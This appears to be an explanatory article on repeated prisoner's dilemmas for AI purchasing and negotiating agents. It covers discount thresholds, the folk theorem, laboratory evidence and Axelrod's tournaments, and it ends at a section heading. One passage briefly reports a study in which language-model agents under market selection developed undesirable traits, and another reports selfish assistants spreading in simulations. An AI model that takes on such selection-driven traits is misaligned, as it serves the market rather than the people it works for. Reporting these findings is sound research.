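# Repeated interaction and when cooperative AI agents pay the people they act for

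## What is a repeated dilemma between AI agents, and what counts as paying the principal?

A repeated dilemma is a situation in which the same parties repeatedly choose between dealing fairly with each other and taking advantage. Each party gains more on any single occasion by taking advantage, yet both do better when both deal fairly than when neither does. Researchers have studied these dilemmas since the 1950s, mostly among people, animals and nations. AI agents, meaning software that negotiates, trades or shares resources with little supervision, can face them too. Each agent acts for a *principal*, the person or organisation whose money is at stake. The practical question is whether an agent that cooperates earns its principal more than one that takes advantage.

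Suppose two manufacturers each have an AI purchasing agent, and every Monday the agents swap one firm's surplus connectors for the other's surplus sensors. Each agent can honour the deal by sending parts of the agreed grade, or shade it by mixing in parts that fall slightly short. Neither firm can inspect what it is getting until its own shipment has left. Each firm gains 3 thousand euros if both agents honour the deal, and 1 thousand if both shade it. If only one agent shades it, that agent's firm gains 5 thousand and the other gains nothing.

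| Gain to the agent's own principal | Counterpart honours | Counterpart shades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent honours | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Agent shades | T = 5 | P = 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that two scientists at the RAND Corporation invented around 1950. In the original story, two prisoners each decide whether to inform on the other. Here, honouring the deal is *cooperating* and shading it is *defecting*. The letters stand for the temptation to defect alone (T), the reward for mutual cooperation (R), the punishment for mutual defection (P) and the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone (S). The values 5, 3, 1 and 0 come from *The Evolution of Cooperation*, where the political scientist Axelrod used them for his computer tournaments between strategies.

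Other numbers would work if they meet two conditions. The first, T > R > P > S, creates the dilemma. The second, 2R > T + S, makes steady cooperation better for the pair than taking turns at shading. If the agents took turns, each firm would get 5 one week and 0 the next, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 it gets from steady cooperation. If T were 7, taking turns would average 3.5, and mutual cooperation would no longer be the best arrangement for the pair. Many theorists prefer a simpler version called the donation game, in which a player who cooperates gives up c so that the other player gains a larger amount b. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) uses this version for most of its results. Its payoffs are T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, which always meet both conditions.

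Suppose the two firms will deal exactly once. Shading earns a firm 5 instead of 3 if its counterpart honours the deal, and 1 instead of 0 if its counterpart also shades. Shading is therefore better whatever the counterpart does. Both agents face the same payoffs and reach the same conclusion, so each firm ends up with 1 when both could have had 3.

### What a second meeting changes

When the game repeats, a player can use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier moves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. Each side can use next Monday's shipment to respond to this Monday's. Shading today still earns the agent's principal an extra 2. But if the counterpart shades from then on, the principal gets 1 instead of 3 in each later week, so the first week of retaliation cancels the gain. Defection is therefore no longer always better, because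 it may change what the other side does next week.

Meeting again is not enough to sustain cooperation, though, if both sides know which round is the last. Neither can answer a defection in that round, so both have reason to defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the next-to-last round either, and Axelrod points out that the same reasoning rules out cooperation all the way back to the first move. His answer is that in most real settings the parties cannot be sure when their last dealing will be.

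A *round* is one play of the game, and a *match* is the whole series of rounds between the same players. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, suggests that a round should last as long as a player needs to notice a change in the other's behaviour and act on it, which might be a week for two companies competing on price. For the purchasing agents, a round is a week only if inspection is quick. If a firm takes a month to discover substandard sensors, the counterpart can ship four bad batches before there is any response, so the round is in effect a month long.

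The *discount factor*, written δ, is the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It combines the chance that the next round happens with the value a payoff loses by arriving a round later. If there is a 90% chance that the firms still deal next week, and a payoff next week is worth 99% of the same payoff today, then δ is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. The higher δ is, the more the prospect of later rounds affects which choice is best now. Game theorists call this influence the *shadow of the future*. How high δ must be for cooperation to pay the principal depends on the payoffs and on how the counterpart responds.

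*Direct reciprocity* is cooperation that lasts because each party responds to how the other has treated it. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, the biologist Robert Trivers listed both a high probability of meeting again and trust between the two parties as requirements, but Axelrod does not require trust. His example is the trench warfare of the First World War, where soldiers on opposite sides often refrained from shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same, against their own commanders' orders. They had no reason to trust each other, but the same small units faced each other for long periods and could retaliate. Axelrod's version is easier to apply to software, since an agent needs only a record of what its counterpart did and a rule for responding.

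### Four strategies, five rounds

Such a rule is called a *strategy*. It fixes the agent's move in every round, given what has happened so far. Four simple strategies come up often.

- *Always-cooperate* cooperates in every round.
- *Always-defect* defects in every round.
- *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the counterpart's previous move.
- *Grim trigger* cooperates until the counterpart defects once, and then defects for the rest of the match.

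Always-cooperate is an *unconditional cooperator*, because nothing its partner does changes its behaviour. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are *conditional cooperators*, because they cooperate as long as their partner does and withhold cooperation otherwise. All three are "nice" in the technical sense that they are never the first to defect, so an observer who saw them play only each other would see only cooperation and could easily miss the distinction.

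Nice strategies differ in how the other player does best against them. Glynatsi and colleagues call a nice strategy a "partner" only if the other player maximises its own payoff by cooperating fully. Always-cooperate is not a partner, however long the match, because a player that defects against it gets 5 in every round instead of 3. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger can be partners if future payoffs carry enough weight.

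Here is what happens when tit-for-tat meets always-defect for five rounds, with neither agent knowing in advance that the match will stop there.

| Round | Tit-for-tat's move | Always-defect's move | Tit-for-tat's score | Always-defect's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
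| 5 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 4 | 9 |

Tit-for-tat loses only the first round, and grim trigger would produce exactly the same table. The two strategies differ when a counterpart defects once and then goes back to cooperating. Tit-for-tat answers with a single defection and cooperation resumes, whereas grim trigger never cooperates again. Grim trigger earns 5 each time the counterpart cooperates after that, but few counterparts that respond to the other agent's moves will keep cooperating with an agent that never does.

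### Three ways to keep score

Tit-for-tat finished that match 5 points behind, with 4 points to its counterpart's 9. An always-defect agent would have scored 5 in its place, so the principal lost only one point by choosing tit-for-tat. Whether the result is a defeat or a minor shortfall depends on the measure, and at least three are in use: the principal's own total, the principal's lead over the counterpart, and the total for all the players together.

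| Own agent | Counterpart | Own total | Lead | Total for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Always-defect | Tit-for-tat | 9 | +5 | 13 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always-defect | 4 | −5 | 13 |
| Always-defect | Always-defect | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Always-cooperate | Always-defect | 0 | −25 | 25 |
| Always-defect | Always-cooperate | 25 | +25 | 25 |

Always-defect is unbeatable if agents are judged by their lead over the counterpart, because it never finishes behind. Tit-for-tat can never finish ahead, because it only copies the counterpart's defections one round late. By the end of a match it has defected either as often as the counterpart or exactly one time fewer, so with these payoffs it finishes either level or 5 points behind. Yet against a tit-for-tat counterpart, a principal gets 15 if their agent also plays tit-for-tat and only 9 if it always defects.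 Axelrod treats it as a main lesson of the subject that reciprocity succeeds by eliciting cooperation from others, without doing better than anyone it meets. He advises players not to be "envious", by which he means striving for a greater payoff than the other player.

In some contests, the goal is to finish ahead of the other player. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) describes "rival" strategies, which never let the other player come out ahead, and notes that these do well in head-to-head matches, while partner strategies do well in large populations. A business relationship can be partly like such a contest, for instance if the two manufacturers also compete for the same customers and the richer one can undercut the other. If being ahead is worth money to the principal, the payoffs T, R, P and S should include that money, and the resulting game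 may not be a prisoner's dilemma.

The total for everyone misleads in a different way. Against always-defect, an always-cooperate agent produces a joint total of 25, all of which goes to the other firm, while a tit-for-tat agent produces a joint total of 13. By this measure, being exploited is better than resisting. The joint total is still worth knowing, and *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports it separately from what each simulated user earns. None of the three columns covers an *outsider*, someone who is affected by the agents' dealings but makes no move in the game.

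An agent "pays the principal" here if it earns the principal a higher total than another agent would have in the same position. Later rounds count for less in that total when δ is below 1, and an average per round is easier to compare when matches differ in length. Neither adjustment includes the counterpart's score.

### The worry about considerate agents

An agent's own total matters beyond its principal because it may decide which agents survive. Users and firms can see roughly how well an assistant serves them, and they can switch to another. If strategies that earn more get copied more often, a process known as *payoff-based selection*, then agents that treat others considerately but earn less will disappear even if nobody set out to remove them. Selection can act on agents that don't know about it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), language-model agents earned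 currency for answering arithmetic problems, and new agents replaced those that went bankrupt. The agents were never told about the market or the possibility of bankruptcy, but the population still developed undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward. The experiment did not involve cooperation.

Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, work out a version of the worry for cooperation itself. In their model people meet at random for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each sends either an unrestricted AI or a "moral" AI that can only cooperate. Everyone can see which kind the other side has sent. Some people are selfish. The rest get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation and will cooperate if they expect the other side to. (Ao and Wu call these people conditional cooperators too, although what they respond to is an expectation about the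 present round, not a record of past ones.)

The moral AI makes cooperation easier at first. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the extra satisfaction worth 3, cooperation without AI requires at least half the population to be of the cooperative type. With the moral AI, it can start once their share passes one sixth, because the restriction makes a promise to cooperate believable. But selfish people also see the restriction, and they defect against the AI's users. If a third of the population is cooperative, 60% of that third use the moral AI in the model, and they earn 1.0 per encounter on average, no more than if everybody defected. Selfish people earn 1.8. Ao and Wu assume that types that earn more become more common over time, so the cooperative share shrinks towards one sixth, and use of the moral AI falls to zero.

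An AI that can only cooperate does so unconditionally, and in a single round its user has no chance to respond. Ao and Wu find that the result can change if people are allowed to refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unrestricted. In one equilibrium, everyone then adopts the moral AI and earns 3, but in others selfish people still do better. Refusal makes cooperation conditional, and repetition can do the same.

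Experiments with language models give similar results. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that selection pushed out the more cooperative models in single-round dilemmas, but increased cooperation when the same players met repeatedly, with a 0.8 chance of another round. Repetition did not stop selfish assistants from taking over groups of 64 in a simulation by Willis and colleagues, where simulated users copied assistants that earned more. The assistants played for 20 rounds, but each could see only how many others had cooperated, not which ones, so it could not respond to a particular partner. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, which would probably slow such a takeover among real users.

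So repetition answers the worry at most for conditional cooperators, as extending the five-round scores shows. Suppose matches last n rounds, some counterparts play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. A tit-for-tat agent earns 3n against a tit-for-tat counterpart and n − 1 against a defector, while an always-defect agent earns n + 4 and n. Tit-for-tat comes out ahead if the share of tit-for-tat counterparts exceeds 1/(2n − 3), which is one in seven for five rounds and about one in a hundred for fifty. An always-cooperate agent also earns 3n against tit-for-tat counterparts, but it earns nothing against defectors however long the match lasts. To beat always-defect, it needs a tit-for-tat share above n/(3n − 4), which is 45% for five rounds, 34% for fifty, and never less than a third. Even then, it comes out ahead only because tit-for-tat counterparts punish defectors. Tit-for-tat earns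 more in the same population, and any counterpart that realizes an agent always cooperates can defect every round without consequence.

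## How likely must another round be before cooperation pays?

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a grim-trigger counterpart is in the principal's interest if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. Against tit-for-tat, δ has to be at least 2/3, because tit-for-tat punishes defection less. These thresholds come from comparing the agent's payoff from cooperating throughout with its payoff from the best alternative. The comparison assumes that the agent knows the counterpart's strategy and that no move goes wrong.

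### The threshold against grim trigger

Suppose one of the two purchasing agents faces a counterpart that plays grim trigger. If the agent honours the deal every week, its principal gets R each week. Next week's payoff is weighted by δ, the following week's by δ², and so on, so the total is R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If the agent shades the deal this week, its principal gets T now. The counterpart then defects for the rest of the match, and the agent's best reply is to defect as well, which brings P in each later week. The total is T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation earns at least as much if

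R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Waiting before defecting doesn't change the answer. As long as both agents have cooperated so far, the expected rest of the match is the same in week 20 as in week 1, so cooperating and defecting compare the same way.

If δ is only the chance of another round, a match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so the threshold of 1/2 means an average of two rounds, including the current one. One later week on average is enough to make cooperation pay, because the first week of retaliation already cancels the gain from shading. A milder punishment raises the threshold. If the firms could still get 2 a week by turning to other suppliers after the deal broke down, P would be 2 and the threshold 2/3.

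### The threshold against tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat lets a defector return to cooperation. An agent can shade the deal this week, accept one week of retaliation while honouring the deal itself, and then carry on as before. It gains T − R = 2 this week and loses R − S = 3 next week. Cooperation is at least as good only if 3δ ≥ 2, or in general

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

An agent that gains from defecting once and then returning to cooperation will gain from doing it again, so below the threshold it can earn more by alternating between the two. Always defecting earns the same against tit-for-tat as against grim trigger, so the condition δ ≥ 1/2 still applies. No other plan can earn more than the best of always cooperating, alternating and always defecting, because tit-for-tat responds only to the previous move. The agent's counterpart is always about to either cooperate or defect, so the agent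 needs only one best move for each case.

| δ | Always cooperate | Alternate, starting with defection | Always defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.21 | 5.25 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 7.81 | 6.50 |
| 0.8 | 15.00 | 13.89 | 9.00 |

The table shows the agent's discounted totals against tit-for-tat, and a different strategy earns the most in each row. In the donation game, both conditions reduce to δ ≥ c/b, where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the other player.

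### Hourly and yearly dealings

δ is the chance of another round multiplied by the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps over the wait, and both depend on how often the agents deal with each other. Suppose money earns 10% interest a year and a business relationship has a 30% chance of ending each year.

| Agents deal | Chance of another round | Weight after the wait | δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
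| Yearly | 0.700 | 0.909 | 0.636 |
| Monthly | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.963 |
| Weekly | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.991 |
| Hourly | 0.99996 | 0.99999 | 0.99995 |

Agents that deal once a year meet the threshold for grim trigger but not the one for tit-for-tat. Those that deal every hour easily meet both, and interest makes little difference to them. This is a reason to expect fast software agents to gain more from cooperation than people who negotiate an annual contract.

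But the advantage depends on the risk of a break-up coming from the passage of time. If there is instead a 60% chance after each deal that the two agents will never meet again, δ cannot exceed 0.4 however quickly they deal. The advantage also depends on quick inspection, because a round in effect lasts until a defection is discovered. If discovery takes k deals, the condition for grim trigger becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/2, so agents that deal hourly but inspect the goods once a year are no better placed than agents that deal once a year.

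The agent also has to take later rounds into account. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, analyses agents that predict the counterpart's next move and pick the best reply for that round alone. These agents act as if δ were 0, whatever its value for their principals, so they can be expected to settle only on outcomes that are stable in a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

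### When both sides know the last round

Suppose the two manufacturers sign a contract for exactly ten Mondays. Both know which week is the last, so the reasoning Axelrod describes, which game theorists call *backward induction*, leads them to shade the deal in week 10, then in week 9, and so on back to week 1. Each firm ends up with a total of 10 instead of the 30 it could have had. The same reasoning applies to a contract for a thousand weeks.

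If a match has a 0.9 chance of continuing after every round, it lasts ten rounds on average, but the players have no known last round to reason backwards from. Cooperation can then be worthwhile in every round. But if both sides know that a contract cannot run past a certain date, they can reason backwards from that date, which undermines cooperation even if the contract will probably end sooner.

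Backward induction also requires that the length of the match be *common knowledge*, meaning that both sides know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from this assumption makes cooperation possible.

Doubt about the counterpart can also make cooperation pay, even when the number of rounds is known. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suppose that one player, Column, thinks there is a small probability q that the other, Row, can only play tit-for-tat. In fact, Row can play any strategy and cares only about its own payoff. If Row ever departs from tit-for-tat, Column learns that Row is not limited to it, and by backward induction both defect until the end. So while many rounds remain, Row earns more by imitating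 tit-for-tat than by defecting for a one-off gain. Column also earns more by cooperating with a player that behaves this way, whether or not that player could do otherwise.

Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds containing a defection has an upper limit that depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the match. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and q = 10%, their formula rules out defection while more than 63 rounds remain, provided the players don't settle on an arrangement worse than another available one. If q is 1%, the threshold rises to 603 rounds. The formula is loose, since when Row is certain to play tit-for-tat, it allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although only the last should contain any. The guarantee is much more useful for agents that will deal thousands of times than for a ten-week contract.

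The kind of doubt also matters. Kreps and colleagues consider players who suspect each other of enjoying mutual cooperation for its own sake. Cooperation then requires both sides to have this suspicion, and even so it is only one possible result. With AI agents some doubt is likely, since a firm seldom knows exactly how a counterpart's agent chooses its moves, but the firm may not suspect that the agent plays tit-for-tat.

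*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Andreoni and Miller, tested the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues on people in the laboratory and concluded that it appears to predict behaviour well. Cooperation fared worse in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989), which simulated games of fixed length where strategies spread according to their payoffs. Defectors eventually exploited and eliminated cooperation, though partial cooperation could flourish for a long time first.

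### What the folk theorem does and does not settle

A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Two grim-trigger agents are in equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2, and two always-defect agents are at any δ. The *folk theorem* shows that patient players can sustain many other outcomes.

James Friedman's 1971 version of the folk theorem covers any outcome that gives every player more than they would get in some equilibrium of the single-round game. Players who discount the future little enough can sustain such an outcome by threatening to return to that equilibrium for good if anyone deviates. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is the threat that grim trigger makes. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove a broader version, which covers any feasible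 outcome that gives each player more than their *minimax* payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. This version always holds for two players, but with more than two it needs an extra condition on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimax payoff and the single-round equilibrium payoff are both P, so the two versions cover the same outcomes, which are all feasible pairs of average payoffs above 1.

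Fudenberg and Maskin also require threats to be credible, meaning it must be in the punisher's interest to carry them out. Grim trigger's threat is credible because nobody gains by cooperating alone with a permanent defector. Tit-for-tat's threat is not credible. If δ is above 2/3 and a tit-for-tat counterpart defects once, retaliating starts a series of alternating defections, and the agent would earn more by continuing to cooperate.

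The theorem covers many outcomes that a principal would not want. Suppose one manufacturer's agent defects every third week while the other's keeps cooperating, and each would defect for good if the other departed from this pattern. The first firm averages 3.67 a week and the second averages 2. At δ = 0.9 this is an equilibrium, because the second firm still does better than the 1 a week it would get after cooperation broke down. With a high δ, steady, equal cooperation can last if both agents expect it, but a high δ is no reason to think they will. Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium, however long the match lasts.

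Doubt about the other player doesn't narrow the range of possible outcomes either. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a long match with a known end can produce any outcome of the endless game, depending on which irrational strategy the players suspect each other of using. This holds however slight the suspicion is.

### When the partner may be a defector

An agent that doesn't know which equilibrium its counterpart expects has to weigh the risk of cooperating with a defector against the risk of defecting on a counterpart that would have cooperated for the whole match.

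Suppose a share x of possible counterparts play grim trigger and the rest always defect, and the agent must choose one of these strategies itself. If it meets a defector, grim trigger earns P − S = 1 less than always-defect in the first round and the same afterwards. If it meets another grim-trigger player, it gives up T − R = 2 in the first round and gains R − P = 2 in each later one. The later rounds have a combined weight of δ/(1 − δ), so the net gain is 2δ/(1 − δ) − 2. Grim trigger breaks even when x times this gain equals (1 − x) times 1, which gives

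x = (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

| δ | Average rounds, if δ is only the chance of continuing | Gain from meeting a grim-trigger player | Break-even share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 16 | 5.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 196 | 0.5% |

At δ = 0.6, an agent should play grim trigger only if at least half of its counterparts do. At δ = 0.9, one in seventeen is enough, because the gain from a single long partnership offsets sixteen first-round losses. Tit-for-tat has the same break-even shares, since it makes the same moves as grim trigger in this population. These shares also match the 1/(2n − 3) found earlier for matches of n rounds, if n is taken as the average number of rounds.

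If strategies that earn more spread through a population, grim trigger spreads when more than the break-even share of the population plays it, and always-defect spreads when less than that share does. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) calls this share the size of always-defect's "basin of attraction", and calls cooperation *risk dominant* if the share is 50% or less. An agent with no idea which of the two strategies it faces should then cooperate. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation is risk dominant when δ ≥ 0.6.

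The payoff S doesn't affect the threshold for grim trigger, but it greatly affects the break-even share. If a lone cooperator lost 15 instead of getting 0, the threshold would still be 1/2, but the first-round loss against a defector would be 16. At δ = 0.75, the break-even share would rise from 20% to 80%.

### What people do in the laboratory

Economists test these predictions by paying people to play the prisoner's dilemma and ending each match at random. Early results gave the predictions only weak support. In an experiment that Roth and Murnighan published in 1978, first-round cooperation rose from 19% to 36% as the chance of another round increased from about 0.1 to 0.9. In their next experiment, first-round cooperation was higher when that chance was 0.5 than when it was 0.9. Their participants played only one match in each condition, against a preset strategy, and did not earn money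 in proportion to their points.

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, corrected these problems with 390 students, who played up to ten matches in each condition and met a new partner every time. A participant rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the match went on. The rounds were so close together that δ was in effect just the chance of another one. As a control, other groups played matches of a known length equal to the average length of the random ones. From the fourth match onwards, they cooperated at these rates:

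| Average number of rounds | Random end | Known end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 27% | 10% |
| 4 | 38% | 21% |

So people responded to the prospect of further rounds, and did not simply cooperate more in longer matches. In the fourth round, 35% cooperated if the match might continue, compared with 11% if they knew it was the last. They also seemed to anticipate a known end from the start, since 35% cooperated in the first round of the four-round matches, compared with 46% in the first round of the random ones. Even so, cooperation in matches with a known end stayed well above the zero that backward induction predicts.

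Dal Bó also tested the threshold by running two payoff tables with a 1/2 chance of another round. The grim-trigger threshold was about 0.54 for the first table, slightly above that chance, and about 0.45 for the second, slightly below it. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first table and 19% with the second. That is a large effect for a small change in payoffs, but 19% is still low. For cooperation to pay with the second table, a person would have needed to believe that well over half of the others would reciprocate.

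Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. One or both of them co-wrote the papers that supplied about two thirds of those choices, but the main results hold in the other papers too. The figures below are the percentages of people who cooperated in the first round of a match.

| Condition | 1st match | 7th match | 15th match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
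| δ below the grim-trigger threshold | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| δ at or above it | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| Break-even share above 50% | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Break-even share 50% or less | 54 | 56 | 63 |

The grim-trigger threshold is good at predicting when cooperation will fail. When δ is below it, most people learn to defect within a few matches. When δ is above it, only about half cooperate on average, and the rate varies widely between experiments. Two experiments in the survey were both above the threshold, but cooperation was very high in the one with a break-even share of about 5% and very low in the one with a share of about 80%.

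Even a break-even share below 50% doesn't guarantee that most people will cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette find high cooperation rates only where the share is very small. Where cooperation is an equilibrium but the share is above 50%, they find rates close to those in single-round games. The break-even share is therefore a better guide than the threshold for someone deciding how an agent should behave, because it predicts behaviour better and reflects the loss from being wrong about the counterpart.

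Most people who cooperated did so conditionally. In an experiment where participants wrote down their strategies, with payoffs that made defection more tempting than usual, 53% chose always-defect when the chance of another round was 0.5, 47% at 0.75, and 14% at 0.9. At 0.9, 39% chose tit-for-tat and 17% chose grim trigger. No more than 2% chose always-cooperate at any of these values. The break-even share for those payoffs falls from about 81% to 22% as the chance of another round rises from 0.75 to 0.9.

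Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that participants were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating with a new partner if the previous one had started by cooperating, and 6 points more likely if the previous match had lasted 15 rounds rather than 5. If a group's expectations start close to the break-even share, a few early encounters could therefore determine whether it ends up cooperating or defecting.

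Software agents may not respond to the chance of another round as people do. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated Dal Bó's experiment with six language models from 2024 and early 2025. The models cooperated 38% of the time whether the chance of another round was 1/2 or 3/4.

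## What did Axelrod's tournaments show, and how much has held up?

The break-even share is useful for choosing between two strategies when every counterpart uses one of them. Real counterparts may use many different strategies, and the mixture determines which agent earns the most. Around 1980, Axelrod tackled this problem by collecting strategies from other people and playing them against each other on a computer. Tit-for-tat won both of his tournaments, and many researchers came to see it as the best general strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Reruns confirm that it was the strongest entry in the second tournament, but it does much worse when moves sometimes go wrong or opponents are more varied. Axelrod's advice not to be the first to defect has held up better.

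### The two tournaments

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) presented the first tournament as a "primer" on how to play the game well. Game theorists in economics, psychology, sociology, political science and mathematics submitted fourteen programs. Each program played a match of exactly 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself, and against RANDOM, which cooperated or defected with equal probability. The program with the most points over all its matches won. In each round, a program got 3 points if both cooperated, 1 if both defected, 5 if only it defected, and 0 if only it cooperated. Two programs that always cooperated would therefore get 600 points each from a match, and two that always defected would get 200 each.

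Each program acted for the author who submitted it. The authors were principals because they had to decide in advance how their programs would respond and could not step in during a match. The tournament scored them by their own totals. But the points mattered only for the ranking, so an author who wanted to win also had a reason to keep the others' scores low, which a firm does not usually have.

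Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest of the fourteen programs and won with an average of 504 points per match. The top eight programs were all nice, and the lowest-scoring of them averaged 472 points, well above the 401 averaged by the best of the rest.

Entrants knew that matches would last 200 rounds, so by backward induction every program should have defected from the start. Instead, the eight nice programs scored close to 600 points in every match with each other. Two of them, one by Tideman and Chieruzzi and one by Stein and Anatol Rapoport, took the known end into account. Each beat tit-for-tat 600 to 595, exactly the score that results from defecting only in the last two rounds. Axelrod still classed both as nice.

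Axelrod then published the first tournament's results and invited entries for a second. Axelrod (1980), in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reports 62 entrants, including academics and readers of computer hobbyist magazines, all of whom could learn from the first tournament. The rules gave each round a 0.346% chance of being the last, so nobody could plan for a known end. In practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths beforehand, averaging 151 rounds, and used the same five for every pair of programs. Anatol Rapoport entered tit-for-tat again, and it won again.

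Neither tournament tested how likely another round must be for cooperation to be worthwhile. With a 99.654% chance of continuing, the break-even share is only about 0.2%, so conditions already strongly favoured cooperation.

### Axelrod's explanation

Axelrod gave four reasons for tit-for-tat's success. It was nice, which kept it out of unnecessary conflicts. It retaliated, so other programs gained little from continuing to defect. It forgave, which allowed cooperation to resume. And it was clear, so other programs could identify its pattern and the benefit of cooperating with it. From this he advised players in general not to be envious, not to be the first to defect, to reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and not to be too clever.

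Forgiveness helped in the first tournament. James Friedman, who proved the 1971 version of the folk theorem, submitted grim trigger, which never forgives. It came seventh, with an average of 473 points. It lost most of its ground to tit-for-tat in matches with two programs that defected early but could still settle into cooperation with a forgiving opponent.

### How much depended on the format

In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) re-examined the full table of scores from the first tournament. (Amnon Rapoport is not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted tit-for-tat.) They point out that tit-for-tat, which can never outscore its opponent in a match, won no matches. Ranking the programs by matches won would have put it last. Scott Feld's program won the most matches, 12, but came eleventh on points.

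Across all the entries, matches won and points earned were practically unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.10. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs the correlation was −0.45, so programs that beat more opponents tended to earn less. Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments* includes a 2012 tournament in which an extortion strategy, which is designed to earn more than its opponent, came second of 19 in matches won and eighteenth in average score. These results don't count against tit-for-tat if it is judged by the total points it earns for its principal.

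A more serious problem is that two programs, by Jim Graaskamp and Leslie Downing, largely determined how the eight nice programs ranked. Axelrod called these two "kingmakers". The nice programs earned nearly the same from each other, so their ranking depended on how they scored against the seven programs that weren't nice, including these two. Downing's program tried to work out how its opponent responded and then chose the moves that would earn it the most in the long run.

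| Program | Average per match | Against Graaskamp | Against Downing | Against RANDOM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | 504 | 597 | 597 | 441 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 310 | 601 | 573 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 433 | 158 | 464 |
| Stein and Anatol Rapoport | 478 | 319 | 200 | 592 |
| Grim trigger | 473 | 307 | 207 | 598 |

Tit-for-tat was the only nice program that cooperated almost throughout with both kingmakers. Leaving those matches out of every program's total drops it from first place to eighth, behind all the other nice programs. It was weak against opponents that didn't respond to its moves. RANDOM cooperates half the time whatever the other program does, so the best reply is to defect in every round, for an average of 3 points a round. Grim trigger soon did this, while tit-for-tat kept cooperating whenever RANDOM had happened to cooperate in the previous round.

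Rapoport and colleagues also changed the format. They divided the 15 programs, including RANDOM, into three groups of five and sent the winner of each group to a final. Across all 756,756 possible divisions, tit-for-tat reached the final most often, in 42% of cases, but won only 11% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%, and Stein and Anatol Rapoport's won 25%.

These were the two programs that defected in the last two rounds, and the scores suggest that their advantage would be worthless to most principals. In one of the finals that Rapoport and colleagues describe, Stein and Anatol Rapoport's program won with 1,796 points, against 1,795 each for tit-for-tat and Nydegger's program. Defecting in the last two rounds earned it 5 + 1 points from each rival, the same as the 3 + 3 from continued cooperation, but lowered each rival's score by 5 points. It also lost 4 points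 against its own copy. If it had cooperated to the end, all three programs would have had 1,800 points, so it won by reducing the others' totals more than its own.

The eight nice programs still did best when the format changed, together winning 99.7% of the two-stage tournaments. Rapoport and colleagues suspect that the payoffs matter too, and that tit-for-tat might not win if a single defection could wipe out the gains from a long run of cooperation. They did not test this, but they cite simulations by Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

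### Running the second tournament again

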